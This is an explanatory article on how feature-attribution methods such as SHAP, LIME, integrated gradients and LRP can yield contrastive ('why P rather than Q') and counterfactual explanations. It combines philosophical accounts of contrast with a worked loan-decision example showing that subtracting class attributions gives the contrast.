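# Contrastive and counterfactual explanations derived from feature attributions

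## What feature attribution scores measure

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature, such as an applicant's income or one pixel of an image, a number for its contribution to that output. People affected by the output often want a different kind of explanation. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for this outcome rather than another, and a counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the outcome to change. Because attribution software is already widely used, much research has tried to derive these two kinds of explanation from attributions. Whether that can work depends on what the attribution scores measure.

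Lending is a common test case, partly because US credit regulations require lenders to explain an automatic refusal by giving the key factors that contributed to it (Albini, Long and colleagues, *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, 2022). A list of features with scores looks like an obvious way to comply.

### Scores, decisions and shares

Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of n feature values, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns a number, the score. A model that chooses among several classes computes one score per class, and its decision is the class with the highest score. With only two outcomes, a single score and a threshold are enough. Albini and colleagues write f(x) for the model's output and F(x) for the decision, which is 1 (the rejection of a loan application, say) if f(x) is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.

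Attribution methods generally divide the score f among the features, rather than the decision F. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) and a recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), both take the function under explanation to be the score of one class. This choice is sensible because a score can change gradually, while a decision can only jump. But two rejected applicants, one just over the threshold for rejection and the other far beyond it, have very different totals to divide, even though the decision is the same. The division of one class's score also doesn't involve the threshold or the score of any other class.

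The result is a list φ₁, …, φₙ with one signed number per feature. Most methods aim for additive attributions, which Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, define by the equation

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ

Here φ₀ is a reference score, typically the model's average output or its output for some neutral input. Feature attribution divides the difference between the score and φ₀ among the features.

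### The Shapley value

That equation leaves the individual shares wide open, since infinitely many lists of numbers have the right sum. The most popular way of fixing them comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how a group of players might split what they earn together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit on a given day, v(S), depends on the set S of employees who choose to work. The marginal contribution of employee i to S is the extra profit when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This amount can vary with S (a second cashier adds little on a quiet day), so the Shapley value of i is a weighted average over every set S that leaves i out:

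φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

|S| is the number of members of S. If the n employees arrive one at a time in a random order, the weight of S is the probability that exactly the members of S are present when i arrives. The Shapley value is i's average marginal contribution on arrival, over all n! orders. With three employees, i arrives first with probability 1/3, arrives last with probability 1/3, and finds only one particular other employee present with probability 1/6. If there are two employees and a payoff of 1 requires both, the second to arrive contributes the whole payoff. Each is second in half of the orders, so each gets ½.

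Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other division meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total payoff (efficiency); interchangeable players get equal shares (symmetry); a player who never adds anything gets nothing (dummy); and the shares in a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each (linearity). Sarpong and Commey sketch why, starting with a game that has a payoff of 1 if every player in a set T is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy condition gives players outside T nothing, so symmetry and efficiency give each member 1/|T|. Every other game is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its shares too.

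### SHAP and its background dataset

A model is not yet a game. The formula requires a payoff for every subset of the features, while a credit model usually expects all its inputs at once and has no output for an application with the debt field missing. SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), fills the gap with averages. In the version that their own estimation algorithm, KernelSHAP, computes, the starting point is a background dataset E of other inputs, often a sample of the training data. The features in S keep the values they have in x, the remaining features take theirs from some member x′ of E, and the model scores this hybrid. The payoff v(S) is the mean of such scores over the whole of E:

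v(S) = average, over all x′ in E, of f(x on S, x′ elsewhere)

With no features present, v is the average score over the background dataset. With all of them present it is f(x). The summation property follows quickly. Begin at the average score and add the features in any order you like: the marginal contributions are successive steps on the way to f(x), so their total is f(x) minus the average score. Every order has this same total, and so does the average over orders:

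φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average score

The literature has three names for the property, which are efficiency, completeness and local accuracy.

Lundberg and Lee's stated definition differs slightly from what KernelSHAP computes. The definition uses a conditional average, taken only over inputs that agree with x on the features in S. KernelSHAP computes the unconditional average, which they treat as an approximation that is valid if the features are independent. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, therefore list KernelSHAP among the methods that define one quantity and estimate another. The two quantities can differ greatly. Merrick and Taly imagine a removals company whose model recommends every male applicant and nobody else. In their data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who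 do not, and 10% are neither male nor good lifters. For a man who lifts well, the score is 1 and the average is 0.9, which leaves 0.1 to divide between the features. The unconditional version credits all of it to sex, while the conditional version gives 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting, even though the model never uses lifting. Lifting gets credit because every good lifter in these data is male, so knowing that someone lifts well raises the expected score to 1.

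Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the theory of causality to argue that the unconditional average is the right one, and that later efforts to improve SHAP through better estimates of the conditional averages are based on a mistake. However, the unconditional average can include unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with inputs X₁, X₂ and their product X₃. Filling in X₃ from some other row almost certainly produces an input whose third entry is not the product of the first two. Nothing like it appeared in the training data, so the model's score for it may mean little. Chen and colleagues consider the conditional version useful for finding out what information a prediction depends on, and the unconditional version useful for finding out how the function itself behaves. The unconditional version therefore seems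 the natural choice for finding out what a model would output for a changed input, since that is a question about the function. Even then, the change is to the numbers entered into the model and need not correspond to anything that could happen to an applicant.

Computing Shapley values exactly is slow in general, because it requires the payoff for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n features, which is over a million subsets when n is 20. Many algorithms therefore sample feature orders or subsets at random. Fast exact methods exist for linear models and ensembles of decision trees.

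### LIME, gradients and integrated gradients

LIME, presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is the best known of several alternatives to Shapley values. It approximates the model near one input with a simpler model. It switches off random parts of the input (words of a text, patches of an image), records the model's score for each altered copy, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a linear function with only a few non-zero coefficients. Those coefficients are the attribution. If there are several classes, LIME treats each one separately. The weights on the copies are a matter of judgement, and with the original choice of weights the summation property can fail. Lundberg and Lee proved that the same kind of regression returns Shapley values under one specific weighting, with no penalty on the number of features. KernelSHAP runs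 that regression on a sample of subsets.

Gradients take even less computation. The gradient of a score with respect to a feature is the rate at which the score changes as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. It is the natural counterpart of a coefficient in a linear model, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives a quick attribution. But the gradient describes the function at only one point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the feature's attribution is 0 even though it alone raised the score.

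Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to follow the straight line from a reference input x′ to x and accumulate the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) ] dα

In the example, with x′ = 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full increase in f. The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, provided the function is differentiable almost everywhere along the line. This is the same summation property as before, with one reference input instead of a background dataset.

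Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller variable along the line from the reference to the input. The Shapley value is ½ for each because raising either variable alone leaves the minimum at 0. They concede that a preference for one result over the other is "somewhat subjective". They also claimed a uniqueness theorem for integrated gradients, but other researchers later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions that single it out within a class of methods. Methods also commonly disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods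 on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### The linear case

For a linear score much of this disagreement disappears. Let f(x) = b + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, and let μᵢ be the mean of feature i in the background dataset. Averaging a linear function over the background comes to the same thing as inserting the means, so v(S) consists of b, a term βⱼxⱼ for each feature j in S, and a term βⱼμⱼ for each feature outside it. When feature i joins S, exactly one term changes, from βᵢμᵢ to βᵢxᵢ. The size of the change does not depend on which features are already in S, and a weighted average of identical numbers is that number:

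φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

The reference score φ₀ is the average score, b + β₁μ₁ + … + βₙμₙ. Lundberg and Lee state the result with φ₀ = b, which is correct only when β₁μ₁ + … + βₙμₙ = 0, for instance when all the means are 0. Integrated gradients gives the same scores as the formula if its reference input is the vector of means, because the gradient with respect to feature i is βᵢ everywhere.

Comparing xᵢ with its mean gives the same attribution however the feature is coded. The plain product βᵢxᵢ implicitly compares xᵢ with zero, and what zero represents may be an arbitrary coding choice. Chen and colleagues give a model in which being male has an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, although the two versions of the model are equivalent.

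### A loan application with three possible decisions

Consider a lender whose model has three inputs: income I, debt D and account history H. Each is a difference from the average applicant, so all three means are 0, and higher values of H stand for a better history. The model computes a score for each of three classes, where "review" means that a member of staff looks at the application before anyone decides:

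approve = 2I − D + 2H

review = D + 2H

reject = −I + 2D − 2H

One applicant has I = 0.5, D = 1 and H = 1, meaning a somewhat higher income, more debt and a better history than average. The approve score is 1 − 1 + 2 = 2, the review score is 1 + 2 = 3, and the reject score is −0.5 + 2 − 2 = −0.5. The decision is review because it has the highest score.

The means are 0 and none of the scores has a constant term, so every average score is 0. Each attribution is therefore the coefficient times the applicant's value, and the attributions in each row add up to the score itself.

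| Score | Income I | Debt D | History H | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| review | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| approve | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

(For the reject score the attributions are −0.5, 2 and −2.)

The Shapley values are exact because the scores are linear, and integrated gradients with the average applicant as its reference gives the same table. An applicant who requests an explanation would normally get the first row, in which history counts most, debt counts half as much, and income doesn't count. In the second row, history still has a value of 2, but debt changes sign. From the first row alone, the applicant could not work out why the application went to review rather than approval, or what would have to change for the lender to approve it.

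## Why-questions with a stated alternative

The applicant's first question is why the decision was review rather than approval. Philosophers and psychologists studied questions of this kind for decades before anyone asked them about a classifier, and they worked out in some detail what an answer must contain.

### Fact and foil

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys this research for computer scientists. The first of its four main findings is that people ask why an event P happened rather than some other event Q, even if they never mention Q. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil. For the loan applicant, the fact is review and the foil is approval.

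Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the alternative was to leave the door closed. It fails if the alternative was to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would also explain that. Similarly, in the loan example, a good account history helps explain why the lender chose review over rejection, but not why it chose review over approval, since the history adds equally to the review and approve scores.

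### The Difference Condition

Lipton (1990) proposed the Difference Condition, which requires an explanation of why P rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of not-Q.

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, applies the idea to two men, Smith and Jones. Only Smith contracted paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause. If Smith had syphilis and Jones did not, the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones became ill. If both men had syphilis, it doesn't explain the contrast, even though it still caused Smith's illness. The condition therefore selects among causes. As in a controlled experiment, we look for a difference between a case where the effect occurs and a similar case where it does not.

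In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis proposes a rival test: cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. The invitation from Monash University explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford in 1979, but his wish to see good friends does not, because he had friends in both places. Suppose, however, that Oxford had also invited him. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. The Difference Condition correctly rules out this explanation because the Oxford invitation is a counterpart to the one from Monash.

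In the loan example, account history is like an invitation from both universities. Debt is different, because it counts towards review and against approval. Income also makes a difference, but in the wrong direction, since it counts only towards approval. Lipton lists this situation, in which several differences work against each other, among the questions that the condition leaves open. (Subtracting one class's attribution from the other's at least puts numbers on the differences.)

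The condition also leaves open what counts as a counterpart. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that does not help explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton thinks the relevant counterpart is usually clear in practice, but admits he has no general analysis of it. The condition is also harder to apply when there are not two actual cases to compare. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is only one thermometer. A classifier's choice between two classes resembles the thermometer case, since there is only one input. Additive attributions avoid this problem because each feature's share of one class's score has an obvious counterpart in the other's, though the shares still depend on the attribution method.

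### Three kinds of contrast

The foil so far has been either another outcome for the same person or the outcome for someone else. Miller reports a classification by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that separates these cases and adds one for changes over time. Each case has a natural equivalent for a machine-learning model.

| Contrast | General form | Foil for a model | Question to the lender |
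|---|---|---|---|
| P-contrast | Why does a have property P rather than Q? | another class | Why review rather than approval? |
| O-contrast | Why does a have P while b has Q? | the decision on another input | Why review for me when you approved my neighbour? |
| T-contrast | Why does a have P now but Q at another time? | an earlier prediction | Why review now when you approved me last spring? |

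An event can need a different explanation for each alternative it is contrasted with. Lipton borrows the example of a famine in India, which a local farmer blames on drought and an official of the World Health Organization blames on the government's failure to store food. Both can be right, because the drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why it struck India rather than other countries.

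The loan model behaves the same way. Suppose the neighbour has the same debt and history as the applicant, D = 1 and H = 1, but an income of 1.5 instead of 0.5. The neighbour's approve score is 3 − 1 + 2 = 4 and the review score is 1 + 2 = 3, so the lender approves. If the applicant asks why they got review when the neighbour got approval, the answer must be income, because nothing else differs. If they ask why the decision was review rather than approval, the natural answer is debt, and an attribution counts their above-average income in favour of approval. An explanation may be accurate about the model and still name the wrong feature for the question.

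A prediction may differ from an earlier one because the inputs changed or because the model did. If the applicant had no more debt than average last spring, with the same income and history, the scores were 3 for approve and 2 for review, and the rise in debt explains the change. But if the lender has since replaced the model, the predictions could differ even for identical applications. No attribution to income, debt or history would then explain the contrast, because only the model changed.

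### Is every explanation contrastive?

Many philosophers have gone further and argued that there is no other kind of why-question. This view, contrastivism, matters for attribution methods because it implies that a list of reasons for "review", with no alternative in view, answers no definite question. The main argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation is an answer to a why-question.
2. The bare question "why P?" can mean several things, depending on the alternative that the speaker has in mind.
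3. These different readings have different correct answers.
4. Questions with different correct answers ask for explanations of different things.
5. "Why P?" therefore has no definite answer until there is an alternative, and every why-question that does have one contains a foil, stated or implied.

Van Fraassen (1980) starts from the first premise in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, and Miller adopts it too. Van Fraassen's best-known example for the second and third premises is the question of why Adam ate the apple. It may mean why he ate it rather than throwing it away, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why Adam rather than Satan ate it. "Because he was hungry" answers the first reading but not the second. Van Fraassen concludes that every why-question compares P with a contrast class, a set of alternatives that did not come true.

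Psychologists reached a similar position by studying conversation. Miller quotes Denis Hilton, who holds that people explain why a puzzling event occurred in one case and not in some contrasting case. If people mostly ask about things that surprise them, the foil is what they expected. In norm theory, an account of how events seem normal or surprising, a why-question implies that the opposite would have been normal. "Why not?" can therefore be a proper reply, because it denies that implication and leaves nothing to explain. Miller also describes a study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon in which some participants described robots and others explained why the robots belonged to a category. Those who described them mentioned more features overall, while those who explained concentrated on the features that distinguished one category from another. This is evidence that people use contrasts, but it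 doesn't show that every explanation needs one.

Miller counts Lipton among the contrastivists, but Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, describes him as sympathetic to contrastivism and agnostic about whether non-contrastive explanations exist. Lipton himself writes only that "many" why-questions are contrastive.

The argument is vulnerable at its last step, which Gijsbers illustrates with the bank robber Willie Sutton. Sutton told a priest that he robbed banks because that was where the money was, but the priest had wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly. A contrastivist concludes that the priest's question was ambiguous, but one can equally say that Sutton did explain why he robbed banks and the priest wanted to know more. On that reading, the question had a definite subject, and the alternatives only identify which part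 of a long answer someone cares about.

Opponents also offer direct counterexamples. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact, usually because they are curious how it fits into the world, and that the answer traces an unbroken chain of causes. Paul Markwick, following Paul Humphreys, gives the example of a copper sample that burns green. Someone might want to know why it had that colour without wondering why it was not red.

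Contrastivists reply that the foil is implicit. In the copper case it is easy to find, since "green" contrasts with all the other colours. But Gijsbers imagines a questioner who wants to know why there is a green flame here and rejects every suggested alternative. The question can then only be read as "why is there a green flame here, rather than there not being one?" This foil excludes nothing, and David-Hillel Ruben called such phrasing a "tedious pleonasm". Miller, following Lipton, adds the practical objection that explaining P rather than not-P would require giving all the causes of P. The reply therefore saves contrastivism only by allowing a foil that does not narrow down which causes to give, which is what contrastivists wanted foils for.

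Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, reconstructs a further objection by Michael Strevens. The objection is that if "why P?" always means "why P rather than not-P?", an answer must also explain why not-P failed to occur, which ordinary explanations of P don't do. This is less convincing because, as Shan notes, a contrastivist can choose a narrower foil. Also, the failure of not-P to occur is just the occurrence of P, so it is hard to see what more the answer would have to explain.

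Reducing contrastive questions to plain ones also has problems. Dennis Temple proposed that explaining "P rather than Q" amounts to explaining P and explaining not-Q. Lipton objected that the contrast can be easier to explain than P alone. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went to *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went out at all. In Gijsbers's example, you are asked why you are sticking a knife into your hand, and you reply that putting your hand in a fire would hurt more. That may explain why you chose the knife over the fire, but it hardly explains why you are using the knife.

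Christopher Hitchcock's version avoids the objection by treating an explanation of why P rather than Q as an explanation of why P, given that one of the two happened. Gijsbers builds a compromise on this idea, in which a contrastive explanation is a fragment of a full explanation, and a full explanation would cover every possible contrast. Since nobody has a full explanation of an everyday event, Gijsbers regards the rest of the dispute as verbal. Shan doubts that the distinction between contrastive and full explanations is still worth drawing if nobody has a full explanation in practice.

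The compromise is more useful for a classifier than for everyday events, because a classifier has a finite list of alternative classes. In the loan example, "Why review?" has two foils, approve and reject, and a lender could answer both. An image classifier with a thousand classes has 999 foils, so someone has to choose. Miller suggests asking the user where possible, and otherwise inferring the foil, for instance from what would have been normal. When people ask why the space shuttle Challenger exploded, "faulty seals" is a better answer than "oxygen in the atmosphere", because the implied comparison is with successful launches, and oxygen is present at every launch. SHAP values are also relative to an implicit baseline, the average prediction over the background dataset, which may not be the comparison the user has in mind.

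### Alternative outputs and alternative inputs

The applicant's second question, about what would have to change, involves a different sort of alternative. A contrastive question specifies an alternative output, such as approval, while a counterfactual answer specifies an alternative input, such as the same application with less debt. The two are easy to confuse because some authors call the foil "the counterfactual case". Miller reserves "counterfactual" for a hypothetical change to a cause and uses "foil" for a hypothetical outcome. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, also state two questions, why a system gave this outcome rather than another for the same input, and whether a different input would have produced the other outcome. But they put both under the heading of contrastive explanation. So does much logic-based work on classifiers, where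 a contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features whose change can alter the decision.

Structural causal models make the relation between the two precise. Such a model is a set of variables with equations that determine the value of each from the values of others. To find out what would have happened in another situation, one sets a variable to a new value by hand and recalculates everything that depends on it. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used these models to define a cause, and Miller's survey gives an informal version of their definition. In that version, one or more variable values are an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold: the values and the outcome both occurred; the outcome would not have occurred with some other values for those variables; and none of the listed values is superfluous.

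The loan model is easy to treat this way, with income, debt and history as variables and the decision as the outcome. In the table, only one feature changes at a time.

| Change | Approve | Review | Reject | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | review |
| debt from 1 to 0 | 3 | 2 | −2.5 | approve |
| income from 0.5 to 1.5 | 4 | 3 | −1.5 | approve |
| history from 1 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | reject |

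By this definition all three features are causes of the review decision, since changing any one of them can prevent it. The definition requires only that the decision be something other than review, without specifying a foil. If the foil is approval, history is no longer a cause, because the approve score minus the review score is 2I − 2D, which does not contain H. Changing the history alone therefore cannot lead to approval.

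In structural terms, Lipton's condition therefore requires two values of the same variable, an actual one that is a cause of the fact and an alternative that would have been a cause of the foil. Debt meets this condition with an actual value of 1 and an alternative of 0. Income also meets it, with 0.5 and 1.5, even though the attribution counted income in favour of approval. The two results are compatible because an income of 0.5 is above the average of 0 but below the alternative of 1.5.

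Contrastive and counterfactual explanations can each exist without the other. The lender would have rejected the application if its history had been average. This counterfactual names a changed input and the resulting decision, but it does not explain why the lender did not approve the application. Now suppose the lender adds a fourth class, fast-track approval, whose score is always one point below the approve score. No application can receive that decision, so no counterfactual leads to it. The applicant can still ask why the decision was review rather than fast-track approval, and the question can be answered by citing the applicant's debt and the fixed one-point deduction.

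Comparing the application with the neighbour's does not need a hypothetical input either, because both applications exist. Lipton suggests that people often make such comparisons as a substitute. They would like to know how Smith's own history would have differed if Smith had stayed healthy, but nobody can observe that, so they look at Jones. With a classifier the substitute is often unnecessary, because anyone with access to the model can change the application and run it again. The reply that debt counted towards review and against approval still leaves out how much less debt would have been enough. Here, with income and history unchanged, the lender approves once debt falls below 0.5.

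## Comparing two outputs by subtracting their attributions

An early method for answering "why P rather than Q?" with SHAP values comes from Rathi (2019), in *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*. The user names a desired class Q, and the program computes SHAP values for Q and for the predicted class P. It then splits the question in two. Its answer to "Why P?" is a list of the features with positive values for P, and its answer to "Why not Q?" is a list of the features with negative values for Q. (The program also uses the second list to choose which features to change in a search for counterfactuals.)

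Rathi tried this on the iris dataset, which contains measurements of flowers from three species. For one flower of species 0, the user asks why it is not species 1. The output gives petal width as the main influence in favour of species 0 and petal length as the main influence against species 1. Both statements may be true, but neither compares the two species, because petal width might favour species 1 just as much.

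### The trouble with two lists

In the loan application, the "Why review?" list contains history (2) and debt (1), and the "Why not approve?" list contains only debt (−1). History also adds 2 to the approve score, so it fails the Difference Condition, but an applicant reading these lists would wrongly conclude that a good account history was the main reason for review. Income appears in neither list, although it is the only feature that favours approval over review.

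Rathi's method in effect follows Temple's proposal to explain P and not-Q separately, but a reason for P is not necessarily a reason for P over Q.

Together, the lists include every feature whose value for P is higher than its value for Q, because such a feature must have a positive value for P, a negative value for Q, or both. But they also include features that don't favour P over Q. A feature with 1 for P and 3 for Q goes into the "Why P?" list, although on balance it favours Q. A feature with equal positive values, like history, goes into the same list, although it favours neither. The reader has no way to separate these features from the real reasons for the contrast.

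### Subtracting one attribution from the other

The repair follows from the linearity of the Shapley value. Treat the gap between the two scores as the output to explain, so that the payoff for a set S of features is v_P(S) − v_Q(S). When feature i joins S, the gap changes by

[v_P(S ∪ {i}) − v_P(S)] − [v_Q(S ∪ {i}) − v_Q(S)]

This is i's marginal contribution to the score of P minus its marginal contribution to the score of Q. The Shapley value averages both with the same weights, so

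φᵢ(P − Q) = φᵢ(P) − φᵢ(Q)

Subtracting one output's attributions from the other's works for a model of any complexity, provided that both sets of attributions use the same background dataset. The differences add up to the gap between the two scores for this input, minus the average gap over the background.

| Feature | Review | Approve | Review − approve | Review − reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
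| Debt | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| History | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |

When approval is the foil, debt favours review by 2, income favours approval by 1, and history contributes nothing to the difference. If the applicant asks instead why the lender did not reject the application, history becomes by far the largest reason, and debt favours rejection over review.

Contrastive attribution in this sense is a graded version of the Difference Condition. It removes a feature that has a full counterpart and keeps the remainder when the counterpart is only partial. It also weighs conflicting differences against each other. Here debt outweighs income by 2 to 1, so the net result is review.

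A feature with a value of 0 adds equal amounts to both scores on average, but changing that feature alone can still alter the gap between them. For example, if the feature widens the gap by 1 when it joins early and narrows it by 1 when it joins late, the two effects can cancel in the average.

### Scores or probabilities

Most classifiers with several classes convert their scores, which are then known as logits, into probabilities with the softmax function:

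p(P) = exp(score of P) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

Dividing one probability by another removes the sum, and taking the logarithm removes the exponentials:

log [ p(P) / p(Q) ] = score of P − score of Q

Subtracting the attributions of two scores therefore explains the log of the probability ratio, and the scores of third classes cancel.

In plain probabilities they do not cancel. The applicant's scores of 3, 2 and −0.5 give probabilities of 0.72 for review, 0.26 for approval and 0.02 for rejection. With an average history, the probabilities are 0.33, 0.12 and 0.55. Review is about 2.7 times as probable as approval in both cases, but the difference between their probabilities falls from 0.45 to 0.21 because the higher probability of rejection lowers both. With the average applicant as the only reference, history gets a Shapley value of 0.15 for this difference, a third of the total,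 which is misleading for someone who asked only about review and approval.

There is a more basic reason to subtract. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), point out that one can add the same amount to a feature's coefficient in every class without changing any probability or decision, while the feature's attribution for a single class changes at will. In the loan model, subtract 2H from all three scores:

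approve = 2I − D

review = D

reject = −I + 2D − 4H

Every applicant gets the same probabilities as before, but history now has an attribution of 0 for review. The "chief reason" in Rathi's answer therefore came from an arbitrary choice in how to write the model. The contrastive attributions are the same in both versions.

The choice between one list and two matters less when there are only two classes. If their probabilities sum to 1, whatever a feature adds to one probability it takes from the other, so φᵢ(Q) = −φᵢ(P). Rathi's two lists then contain the same features with opposite signs, and subtraction doubles every number. Two separate scores don't always have opposite attributions, as the version with history in both shows.

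### Which methods allow subtraction

Subtraction is exact when a method is linear in the output it explains, meaning that its attribution of a difference equals the difference of its attributions. Shapley values, raw gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients with a fixed reference input are all linear in this sense. LIME's regression is too if it uses the same altered copies of the input for both classes and keeps every feature. But LIME usually selects a few features for each class separately, so a feature may be missing from one list only because other features were selected instead.

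Sampling causes a milder problem. Two SHAP estimates from separate random samples each contain errors, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines those errors. Treating the score difference as the model's output and explaining it in a single run is safer.

Many heatmaps show only the absolute value of a gradient, which breaks linearity. The problem is easy to see in the loan model, where the gradients are just the coefficients.

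| Feature | Gradient of review | Gradient of approve | Difference of the sizes | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Debt | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| History | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Taking absolute values before subtracting the maps would erase debt, the main reason for the decision. Subtracting first and then taking absolute values gives debt and income 2 each. Those sizes are correct, but they hide that the two features have opposite effects.

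Clipping negative values to zero before subtracting has a similar effect. Debt's attributions of 1 and −1 become 1 and 0, so the contrast shrinks from 2 to 1. If the clipping comes after the subtraction, debt's contrast stays at 2, but income's −1 becomes 0, so the result no longer shows that any feature favoured the foil. Dividing each map by its own maximum also prevents exact subtraction, because it puts the two maps on different scales.

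### Heatmaps that distinguish classes

Work on image classifiers gave researchers a practical reason to subtract attributions. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score of one class and passes it back through the network to the pixels, dividing each neuron's share of the score, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed into it. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) made LRP maps of test images for the three most probable classes and for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. On three standard networks, the maps for different classes were almost identical. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the map highlighted both animals whether it was supposed to explain "zebra" or "elephant". They argue that this happens because only active neurons can pass relevance back, and the image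 determines which neurons are active regardless of the class being explained.

Their remedy, contrastive LRP, makes a second map for an opposite concept such as "non-zebra", subtracts it from the first, and sets negative values to zero. One version makes the second map by spreading the target's score evenly over all the other classes. The other reverses the signs of the target's own weights in the last layer. It uses no other class, so it contrasts the evidence for "zebra" with the evidence against it.

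Both versions separated the zebra from the elephant. In a test on 50,000 images, Gu and colleagues covered a small patch around the most relevant pixel and measured how far the activation for the true class fell. On AlexNet, the drop was 0.209 with the even-spread version and 0.162 with ordinary LRP. On the deeper VGG16 network, the even-spread version's drop was only slightly larger, at 0.384 compared with 0.371, and Guided Backpropagation, which is not contrastive, reached 0.448. Gu and colleagues also concede that the maps for similar classes still look similar.

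Subtracting the same amount for every rival class can make the map highlight the wrong input. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, construct a small network where this happens because the equal penalties cancel the relevance of the neuron that produced the target's score. They instead start the backward pass with the gradient of the softmax, which is p(P)(1 − p(P)) for the target class P and −p(P)p(s) for each rival class s. A second object in the picture usually has a fairly high probability, so its class gets a large subtraction, while absent classes get almost none.

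They tested this on the second most probable class, which often corresponds to a less prominent object. Covering their method's top-ranked patch lowered that class's probability more than covering any other method's did. Covering ordinary LRP's top-ranked patch raised the probability, which suggests that LRP had highlighted the main object instead.

Dividing those starting values by p(P)(1 − p(P)) gives the weighted contrast that Wang and Wang propose for back-propagation methods in general:

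φᵢ(P) − Σ αₛ φᵢ(s), with αₛ = p(s) / (1 − p(P))

The weights αₛ add up to 1 over the rival classes. For the loan applicant, they are 0.92 for approval and 0.08 for rejection, which gives a weighted contrast of −0.89 for income, 1.77 for debt and 0.30 for history. History has a small positive value because it counts strongly against rejection, an unlikely outcome. The weighted contrast thus addresses the broader question of why the outcome is review rather than anything else.

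Wang and Wang criticise subtracting only the strongest rival, because this leaves out what distinguishes the target from the third class. Leaving that out is correct for a person who has one definite foil in mind. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) addresses this narrower question, "Why P, rather than Q?", for images. Its method combines gradients with a weighting of the network's internal activation maps and does not alter the picture. Averaging over all the rivals is the weakest option when there are many. With 200 bird species, each rival counts for 1/199, and the resulting map hardly differs from the ordinary one.

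The weighted contrast is also cheap. By the chain rule,

∂p(P)/∂xᵢ = p(P)(1 − p(P)) × [ ∂(score of P)/∂xᵢ − Σ αₛ ∂(score of s)/∂xᵢ ]

so anyone who starts the backward pass from the probability instead of the score gets the weighted contrast, up to a constant factor. But the equivalence holds only at one point. Shapley values and integrated gradients compare the input with a reference at which the probabilities, and therefore the weights, are different. For those methods, explaining the probability is generally not the same as taking a weighted contrast of the score attributions.

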